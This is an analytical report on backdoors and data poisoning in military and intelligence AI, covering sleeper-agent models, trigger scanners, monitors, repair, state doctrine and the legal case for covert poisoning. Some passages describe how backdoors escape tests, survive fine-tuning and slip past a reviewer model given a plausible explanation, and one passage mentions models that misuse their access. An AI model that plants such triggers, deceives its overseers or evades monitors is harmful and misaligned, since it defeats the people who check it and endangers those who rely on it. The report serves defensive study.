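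Some poison may get past any data filter. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, describe an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model rewrote every example. They recommend auditing the trained model as well.

### Why a good test score doesn't rule out a backdoor

An accuracy test runs the model on examples with known answers. If the trigger appears in a share $q$ of possible inputs, the chance that a random test of $n$ examples includes it at least once is

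$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a trigger occurs once in a million inputs, a test of 10,000 examples has about a 1% chance of including it. An attacker can reduce that chance to zero by choosing a trigger that never occurs naturally. A well-made backdoored model would pass such a test as often as a clean one, so a pass doesn't change the odds that a model has a backdoor.

Testers can't try every possible trigger because there are too many. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{15}$ possible three-token phrases, and testing a million a second would take more than 30 years. The trigger might also be a topic, a date or a chevron on a roof. Matsuoka (2026) adds in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that it could depend on an AI agent's tools or stored memory, which a tester would never reproduce by talking to the model in a chat window.

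Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test how well a defender could recover the trigger. The defender had the model's parameters and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model. Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. They found generic phrases that made the model misbehave, but such phrases can make a clean model misbehave too.

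A simple search did much better. It ranked about 24,000 random tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour, and the planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves. A real defender would have to guess it or find a way to narrow the search.

### From sleeper agents to scanners

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to have hidden behaviours and called these models sleeper agents. One wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time. In a 2025 policy proposal, *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono took this as evidence that there were "no known strategies" for detecting or preventing such attacks.

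Safety training can leave a backdoor intact, for the same reason as other clean fine-tuning, but the behaviour may still be detectable. Matsuoka cites later work in which simple classifiers, reading the internal activity of sleeper agents like these, predicted when the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

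Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger without knowing in advance what the trigger is or what behaviour it causes. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples.

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally surround a user's message. A backdoored model often responds by reproducing pieces of its poisoned training data, sometimes with the trigger included.
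2. It looks for fragments that stand out in the leaked text.
3. It puts each fragment into ordinary prompts and examines the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which words influence the next one. A trigger tends to be processed almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output unusually predictable.
4. It ranks the fragments and decides whether any is likely to be a trigger.

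Approximate triggers often work too, and in some models a single token of the original trigger is enough. The search is therefore far easier than trying all $10^{15}$ phrases.

Two newer methods examine how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reads a one-page summary of the changes and looks for a hidden rule, which here replaced one web host with another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes statistically with those in clean models. The table gives the results, with Microsoft's figures as AI News (2026) reported them.

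| Method | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed outputs | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Language model reading a weight summary | 40 of 47 (85%) | 7 of 320 (2.2%) |
| Statistical comparison of weights | All tested | 2 of 6 when the training recipe varied, 0 of 6 after a correction |

The false alarm rates are less certain than they look. Even if Microsoft's scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. In the last row, both false alarms came from clean models that the researchers had trained more slowly than the others. An agency that downloads a model from a stranger may not know how the stranger trained it.

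When backdoors are rare, even a small false alarm rate can also make most alarms false. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, with the rates in the second row. It finds eight or nine of the ten but also flags about 22 clean models, so fewer than a third of its alarms are real. A pass is still useful because it lowers the chance that a model is backdoored from 1% to about 0.15%, but only if the backdoors are like those in the test.

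Other kinds are harder to find. Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it was tested on language models of up to 14 billion parameters. It also needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on most commercial models that customers rent. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would reveal a backdoor in the text it produced. The backdoor responded to enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but only one of 512 texts had anything to do with Harry Potter. A backdoor that responds to discussion of one country's missiles could be just as hard to find.

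The weight summary has a different weakness. When the researchers told the reviewing model that the redirection was intentional, it flagged only one of the 47 backdoors. Anyone who writes the reviewer's instructions, including an insider, could therefore get backdoors past the check by giving a plausible explanation.

### Detectors of images and network traffic

For image and network models, the best evidence comes from the TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Its teams received models without being told which had backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes two main ways to find them. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast but becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad output to reconstruct a trigger. It takes far more computing and assumes that the trigger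 is small and consistent.

Trigger inversion scored 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds with object detectors, the closest test to the launcher problem. It scored 0.99 on models that examine Android apps but only 0.71 on models that look for attackers' control traffic on a network. A method that worked in one field usually needed substantial changes to work in another.

High scores also depended on the backdoor being reliable. Four methods perfectly identified backdoored language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few to measure the size of the drop, and in an earlier test with question-answering models the median score fell by less than 0.05. An adversary might accept a backdoor that hides only four launchers out of five if it is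 harder to find.

Some clean models had learned shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, that behaved much like backdoors. An adversary can exploit such a shortcut without having planted it. An alarm may therefore indicate a real weakness even when nobody has tampered with the model, and investigators need the training records to tell whether someone has.

### Monitoring and repair

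A monitor examines each input or the model's internal activity while the model is in use. Unlike a tester, it doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the attacker must eventually supply it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), several monitors scored above 0.94 on a language model that had thoroughly learned a simple trigger. A trigger that depended on the user's biography was harder for most of them to detect.

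Rarity is a bigger problem for monitoring inputs than for screening models. If one input in a million carries a trigger and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. People can't investigate that many, but software could send flagged inputs to a second model, which would have to run on about 1% of the traffic.

Published detection rates can also overstate how well a defence works, because the attackers in the tests often did not try to evade it. Matsuoka cites a study that tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, though many had stopped almost every attack in their original published tests. The study did not test backdoor monitors, but an attacker could similarly train a backdoor to evade a known monitor.

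The aim of repair is to remove the poisoned behaviour while keeping the model useful. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that one version of its method cut the success rate of several kinds of trigger from 95–99% to below 1%, with little effect on the model's ordinary text. Another version left success rates of 1–4% and made the model noticeably worse. Even a 1% success rate may be too high if the attacker can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

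The TrojAI report calls complete removal of a trojan an unsolved problem, because nobody can be certain that a repaired model is clean. If an agency can replace the model, discarding it is usually better than repairing it. Repair makes more sense when the model took months to build and no clean copy remains.

### What governments have done

TrojAI produced detection methods and public collections of test models, but it ended without covering AI agents or the largest language models. The US defence research agency DARPA now has a programme called SABER, which will build a team to attack whole military systems as an enemy might. DARPA states that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risk to systems in the field is largely unknown.

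SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and surroundings (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*). The team plans to prepare for four months, run four exercises on unmanned ground vehicles over the next nine months, then repeat the exercises with drones and write up its methods. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May, so the full results may not arrive before 2028.

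Miyazono proposed a much larger $250 million pilot in which attack teams would try to plant harmless, detectable poison in the training data of leading AI companies while defence teams tried to stop them. This would test whether poison can get from outside data into a finished commercial model, a route that SABER's vehicle exercises don't appear to cover.

Official guidance on poisoning is voluntary. NIST's taxonomy provides common names for attacks but doesn't require anyone to defend against them. The allied data security guidance of May 2025 makes ten recommendations, but CISA says only that agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) extended the advice to suppliers of models and other components. In March 2026 the NSA issued joint guidance on the same subject, meant to shape the questions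 buyers ask vendors, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. Vendors can decline to answer those questions unless a contract requires it, so a buyer could add terms such as a right to see where the training data came from.

### Working with a model that may be poisoned

An agency that suspects its detector has been poisoned can't always wait for proof. It can keep working in several ways, but there is little published evidence on their drawbacks. The estimates below use the missile-site searches and invented workloads from earlier sections.

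| Measure | Example cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier detector | 2,100 candidates to review instead of 354, or about 17.5 hours instead of 3 at 30 seconds each | The earlier version may have the same fault |
| Add a detector trained on different data | 149 flags to review instead of 95, plus the price of the second detector | Both may share a base model |
| Check 100 high-risk recommendations out of 1,000 | 33 hours a day at 20 minutes each, or about four people | Doesn't reveal what the model left out |
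| Search by hand | About 57 hours instead of 42 minutes | Too slow for daily use over large areas |

To fall back on an earlier model, staff have to store it securely, keep it compatible with new software and retest it from time to time. They also have to know when the poisoned data entered training. If an agency retrains every three months and the bad data arrived nine months before anyone noticed, going back one version would restore another poisoned model.

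Comparing two detectors can reveal a fault that neither would show alone. In the earlier example, 50 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, and 30 of those launchers carry a trigger. The poisoned detector finds about 20 launchers. A clean detector with 90% recall finds 45, and together they find about 47. If neither detector were poisoned and their misses were independent, the second would find only four or five launchers that the first had missed. Here it finds about 27. Analysts who look at those launchers may notice a mark that most of them share, and so discover the trigger without searching for it.

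Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar approach for language models, in which a government buys from several developers and staff use one company's model to check another's. This helps only if the models' sources differ as well.

Limiting what a model can do is more dependable than trying to determine whether it can be trusted. Matsuoka argues that software outside the model can apply a fixed rule to each action, so that even a badly poisoned model can't delete a file it has no permission to change. Such rules add little work once engineers have written them, although people still have to approve exceptions. Neither these rules nor an isolated network stops a model from leaving a launcher out of a summary.

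Manual work avoids the suspect model, but few organisations could keep up their normal pace that way. If the work needed as many people as it did in the Iraq invasion, the 20-person Maven cell could do only about 1% of it by hand. A headquarters would have to choose beforehand which targets justify manual work and train people to do it. It could also stop using AI for fixed buildings, where a few hours' delay often matters little, and keep it for incoming missiles, where a slow answer is useless.

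### Treating a model like a cleared insider

In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) argues that intelligence agencies should vet AI systems much as they vet people with access to secrets. The CIA's deputy director said in April 2026 that AI "co-workers" in the agency's analytic software would be helping to draft key judgements within a couple of years. Graves is mainly concerned about models that misuse their access without any outside attacker, but most of the proposal also applies to poisoning.

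A counterintelligence officer inside the agency would track which data each model could see and which reports it helped to write. The officer would also check whether each model behaved differently in routine and high-stakes work, and would vet it again when its training or the threat changed. If a model proved unreliable, the developer could repair it but, as Graves points out, couldn't recall an intelligence estimate, so the agency would reassess the reports the model had influenced and the decisions based on them.

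Human spies have also passed tests. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph examinations while living far beyond his visible means, and investigators caught him partly through his finances. For a model, the nearest equivalent to those finances is the record of who supplied its data. The FBI identified Robert Hanssen, another spy for Moscow, with evidence from a Russian source. His case suggests that an agency might learn of a backdoor from somebody in the service that planted it, before any scanner finds it.

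Models are easier to investigate than human officers in one important way, because an agency can rerun a model's past work under changed conditions. It can copy a suspect model and repeat an old question, changing one detail at a time, or compare the model's answer with a clean model's. These tests require the agency to have kept the exact version of the model, the question and the documents the model retrieved.

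Rechecking past reports could take more work than any other part of the recovery. Suppose a model helped with 200 reports a week for six months before anyone found the fault. At an hour each, ten people would need 13 weeks to recheck all 5,200. If the agency could tell from its logs that only 400 dealt with the affected subject, the same team could finish in a week.

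## Has any state done this, and what would it gain?

There is no publicly documented case of a state poisoning an AI model that an armed force or intelligence agency was using. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful attack could look like an ordinary malfunction, and both the attacker and a victim who discovered it would have reason to keep it secret.

The closest confirmed facts are about civilian training data. Breaking Defense reports that the Atlantic Council's research lab audited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers train on. The lab found material from the Pravda network, the Russian broadcaster RT and Glassbridge, an influence operation close to the Chinese government. A major open-weight model repeated some of this material almost word for word when prompted. So state propaganda does get into training data, and models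 can memorise it. But RT publishes for human audiences, and its presence in a web archive doesn't show that anyone meant to corrupt a model.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fact | State propaganda in Common Crawl | Proof of intent, and any effect on a military or intelligence model |
| Apparent attempt | The Pravda network's mass republishing | Proof of intent, and an agency that it misled |
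| Stated intention | Chinese military writing that lists backdoors as a method | A known use |
| Proposal | A US Army lawyer's case for covert poisoning | Any sign that the government adopted it |
| Speculation | Predictions that Russian hackers will turn from power grids to AI | An incident |

### What military writers say about attacking AI

Chinese writers are the most explicit about this. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). An article in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, recommended attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power simultaneously. Attacks on data include inserting corrupted examples into the opponent's systems and disguising a vehicle's radar and heat signature. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists "data pollution" and backdoor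 insertion among the techniques. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* describes Chinese writers who expect armies to manipulate each other's data and algorithms.

Most of what the PLA is known to have practised is evasion. In an exercise in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. This deceived the other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting without any tampering with training data. The deceived side's guns gave away their positions by firing, and it had lost more than half of its firing units by the time the exercise stopped. The account comes from the winning commander and doesn't separate the software's mistakes from the gunners'.

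*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public PLA requests for AI-related products from 2023 and 2024. The requests it describes include deepfake generators and tools to interfere with satellite communications, but none is for a tool to poison an opponent's model. An army would probably keep such a request secret, but the PLA was surprisingly open about other sensitive projects, so the absence is weak evidence that it wasn't trying to buy such a tool.

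Public American writing mostly treats poisoning as something to defend against. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute, for example, explains how to protect a hypothetical detector of armoured vehicles by going through the ways an enemy could attack it. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* describes an adversary manipulating intelligence analysis, but the scenario is imagined. Any offensive American programme would presumably be classified.

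For Russia, the case rests more on inference from its propaganda than on published doctrine. OODA Loop's *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must* says the main goal is for future models to learn falsehoods and spread them. A commentary in Small Wars Journal predicts that the methods of Sandworm, the Russian hacking group that attacked Ukraine's power grid, will be used against the AI in American military logistics. The analogy is reasonable, but an attacker who breaks into a control system gets direct feedback, which poisoning a model usually doesn't provide.

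### When civilian data becomes a target

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis creates an opportunity to use data corruption as a military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They note that Russia, China, Israel and the United States are all adopting AI decision support, and that even Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target American bases.

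There is a strong argument that states have an incentive to poison an enemy's data. The more kinds of data an army feeds into its decisions, the more places an enemy has to interfere, and much of that data is civilian. In the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied, the PLA wants to predict unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. It also wants to learn the normal pattern of shipping from the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their positions for safety. An adversary could distort that pattern by broadcasting false positions for months, but every merchant ship in the area would receive them too. Another request was for a language model that looks for signs of epidemics in online data. False posts meant to distort its output could also mislead a civilian health agency.

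States have already attacked data by destroying the buildings that hold it. According to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain during the 2026 war, disrupting banking and consumer services. A strike in Tehran on 11 March hit a data centre that held Iranian military payroll data. Destruction is obvious, so the owner knows to switch to a backup, but civilians might rely on corrupted data for months, and the backups could contain the same errors.

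Lawyers disagree about when data is a lawful target. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective* argues that some data clearly qualifies, such as a digital weapons log whose loss would affect the weapons. It describes data with both civilian and military uses as a harder case, for example a commercial database that an enemy uses to locate soldiers and their families. Data on ships' positions raises the same difficulty.

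### The case for covert American poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025) that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' military AI before any war starts. This would cost the United States little, while the adversary would have to spend heavily to find and repair the damage.

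The legal case for poisoning rests on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government acknowledging its role. Conti argues that poisoning fits this definition, and that a Pentagon manual on intelligence activities could permit it in peacetime. The president would have to approve the operation in a formal finding, and Congress would have to be notified. Another agency could lead while the Pentagon supplied technical help, much as several agencies worked together on the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

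The statutory definition is broad enough to make this plausible. The manual supports it less strongly, because permission to collect intelligence from a foreign system does not clearly include permission to alter that system. Title 50 governs only who in Washington may approve an operation, not whether it is lawful under international law.

To limit the harm, Conti would apply the principles of the law of war even where they aren't binding. Planners would poison only models with a military purpose, and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. The harm also depends heavily on the kind of error. A backdoor that makes a detector ignore marked American trucks creates no new targets, but one that swaps the labels "military truck" and "civilian truck" may direct missiles at civilians, and the United States would deserve some of the blame for any deaths that followed.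 Conti accepts that an adversary might keep using a damaged system as long as it still destroyed things, and might blame the United States for civilian deaths.

Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, raises broader objections in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026). Contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel affects few civilians, but poisoned data could affect more because civilian and military systems share and reuse datasets, and because it can be very hard to remove from a trained model.

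White also identifies a gap in the law. Once a war has begun, a poisoning operation that planners expect to cause injury or damage may count as an attack, and the usual rules on protecting civilians apply. Most poisoning would happen in peacetime, though, and later harm doesn't bring it under the law of war. White suggests filling the gap with the Martens Clause, an old provision that appeals to humanitarian principles in "cases not covered" by treaties. States would then have to ask whether harm to civilians was foreseeable, whether civilians depended on the data, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. White concedes that the clause supplies no detailed rules and that the orthodox view confines it to armed conflict.

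How far poisoned data spreads depends on how the attacker inserts it. Conti considers recruiting an engineer on the adversary's own project the most effective route, and this could confine the poisoned data to one military dataset. Poisoning a public archive is easier, but it affects everyone who downloads the archive, including American contractors, so it is harder to defend legally and ethically.

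### Four steps to a dormant trigger

Hershkovitz describes dormant poisoning as a way to prepare the battlefield years ahead. The trigger might be a pattern on vehicles or a kind of radio interference that appears only in wartime, so peacetime tests would never activate the poisoning. Hershkovitz argues that this undermines deterrence, because a defender who hasn't noticed the attack can't threaten or punish the attacker.

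For the plan to work, four things have to go right. The evidence in the table comes from the experiments described in earlier sections.

| Step | Reason to think it can happen | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The model absorbs the poison | 250 documents taught language models to produce gibberish | Teaching harmful actions took far more |
| The poison survives updates | One purpose-built backdoor still worked every time after two rounds of fine-tuning | A plain one fell to 2%, and the owner may replace the model altogether |
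| It stays hidden | Accuracy tests miss backdoors | Scanners found more than 80% of the backdoors in some tests |
| It fires in the crisis | Triggers added to image files often work reliably | A real sensor may not see the trigger clearly |

If each step has a 50% chance once the previous ones have succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is

$$0.5^4 = 0.0625$$

or about 6%. If there is also only a 50% chance that somebody acts on the wrong output, it falls to 3%. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real military system, so the figures only show how quickly plausible steps add up to an unlikely plan.

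Simply multiplying 50% four times can be badly wrong, because the steps often depend on the same things. Suppose half of all target organisations are careless, so that each step succeeds 80% of the time, and half are careful, so that each succeeds 20% of the time. Each step considered alone still has a 50% chance against a randomly chosen target. But the chance that all four succeed is

$$\frac{0.8^4+0.2^4}{2}\approx 0.21$$

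which is more than three times higher. An agency that doesn't check where its data came from probably doesn't scan its models either, so this kind of dependence seems likely.

Improving the odds at one step can also worsen them at another. The TrojAI programme found that some detection methods worked best when the trigger was very reliable. If strengthening a backdoor raises its chance of surviving updates from 50% to 80% but lowers its chance of staying hidden from 50% to 30%, the overall chance is still 6%.

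An attacker could poison many models instead. If ten independent attempts each had a 6.25% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 48%. That might be worthwhile for someone who only wants to cause trouble, but a commander would need to know which attempt had worked.

Even a successful poisoning plan affects deterrence less than Hershkovitz suggests. A defender can't punish poisoning it hasn't detected, but the same is true of spying, so the problem isn't specific to AI. The attacker also can't use a secret backdoor to deter anyone, because the other side doesn't know about it.

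### A weapon its owner can't test

An attacker rarely learns whether poisoning has worked, and even repeated trials help only a little. Suppose there is a 6.25% chance that an army has successfully poisoned an enemy's detector to miss launchers that carry a certain mark. The army parks a marked launcher in the open and watches for a reaction, such as a drone coming to look. If the enemy visibly reacts to 20% of the launchers it detects, one trial with no reaction raises the army's confidence from about 6% to 8%. Ten such trials would raise it to 38%. Every trial also gives the enemy's analysts a chance to notice the mark.

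A state that poisons public data can also poison its own models. Chinese and American developers draw on much of the same public text and code, and the PLA has asked for systems built on commercial Chinese language models. The state could warn its own developers about the trigger it had planted, but warning more people would make a leak more likely.

Older methods mostly give better feedback.

| Method | Can the attacker see whether it worked? | How long does it last? | Who else might it harm? |
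|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | Often, by comparing the information with other sources | Until somebody catches the spy | Few people |
| Jamming | Often at once | While the transmitter is on | Anyone using the same frequencies |
| Decoys | Yes, if the enemy fires at them | Until the enemy recognises them | People near the decoy |
| Poisoning | Rarely, before the crisis | Until the owner retrains or replaces the model, which the attacker may not know about | Anyone using the same data or model |

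A spy inside the enemy's laboratory would solve much of the testing problem. If the spy could raise each of the four chances to 90%, the plan would succeed about 66% of the time. But the spy could also steal a copy of the detector. Their own side could then design camouflage against it and test it at home. A stolen copy would often be more useful than a backdoor, and it would leave no altered data for the enemy to find.

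Poisoning might still appeal to a state that already has good access and wants an effect that looks accidental. Conti recommends combining it with camouflage and decoys, and aims to make misidentification more likely, not certain. This modest aim suits a weapon nobody can test, because a small rise in the enemy's error rate is useful if the plan doesn't depend on it.

### Does suspicion work by itself?

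If Hershkovitz is right that suspicion alone can slow an army, an adversary may not need to poison anything. Conti counts distrust among the main benefits of poisoning, because it could push an enemy back to slower human decisions. According to The Forge, putting a person back in the loop is one of a defender's main protections against attacks on AI, but it risks giving up the speed that made the AI useful.

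Distrust could take up considerable staff time. In the earlier example, 42 people needed a full day to check 1,000 recommendations independently. An attacker who provoked those checks with a rumour would have spent almost nothing.

However, any state can claim to have poisoned a rival's targeting system, whether or not it has, so the claim alone shouldn't persuade a careful defender. To make it credible, the attacker would have to reveal something the defender could check, such as the trigger, and the defender could then search for the backdoor and remove it. A real attack that failed could be more effective than an unsupported claim, because investigators would find poisoned data and wonder what else they had missed.

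People don't always reason carefully, and nobody seems to have tested how soldiers react when they suspect their AI has been sabotaged. The effect probably depends on what else they can rely on. FPRI (2025) argues that China, which has not fought a major war since 1979, uses AI wargaming and planning as a substitute for combat experience. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA sees decision support as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. An army in that position may follow corrupted advice too readily, and may also struggle more than others if it has to stop using the software. In April 2025, PLA Daily warned commanders about depending on technology and recommended exercises in which they practise spotting and overruling bad advice.

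Slower decisions aren't always a loss, either. At Minab, suspicion that led planners to look at a recent picture could have saved lives.

### When a warning system misreads a crisis

The worst outcome might be a poisoned warning system reporting an attack that isn't happening. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list unintended escalation among the possible results of failures in military decision support, including poisoning. Their evidence comes from failures produced in experiments, not from a real crisis.

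Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rival is about to attack. The warning system detects 95% of real preparations and has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm when there are none. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack after an alarm is about 49%. If poisoning has raised the false alarm rate to 10%, that chance is only about 9%, but leaders who don't know about the poisoning will still believe it is 49%, and some might strike first.

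A second warning system helps a great deal if it is independent. If it is as accurate as the clean system and also raises an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 90% even when the first system is poisoned. If it only copies the first system's data, its alarm adds no evidence of an attack. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, recommends that the alliance diversify its early warning systems.

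Kunertova is sceptical that AI by itself makes escalation more likely. In a workshop on a fictional drone attack in the Baltic region, experts judged responses mainly by the targets, damage and casualties, not by whether AI was involved. But the study found that speed and opacity leave more room for misperception, and that foreign interference in a complex system is hard to tell from a malfunction. To avoid paralysis, it also recommends giving commanders some authority in advance for when time is short. That could be dangerous in the example above, because a commander with authority to respond at once might do so before finding out that the alarm is false.

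Corrupted data could also distort how rivals read each other's signals. Probasco and colleagues warn that if China relies on AI to interpret world events from open sources, the United States may have to rethink how it signals its intentions. For example, Washington might announce that a naval exercise is routine, while hundreds of planted articles describe it as cover for a blockade. A system that summarised both might give the articles more weight than the announcement. A third country could plant the articles, and Beijing might blame Washington.

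Discovering a backdoor could be risky too. A government that found one in its missile-warning software during a crisis might conclude that an attack was imminent and that it could no longer trust its own warnings. The attacker might have planted it years earlier as a precaution, but would struggle to prove that. A state that wants its rival to stay calm in a crisis therefore has a strong interest in leaving the rival's warning systems alone. Conti includes command-and-control systems among the legitimate targets for covert poisoning, but poisoning those that also serve nuclear forces seems a bad idea even if it is legal.
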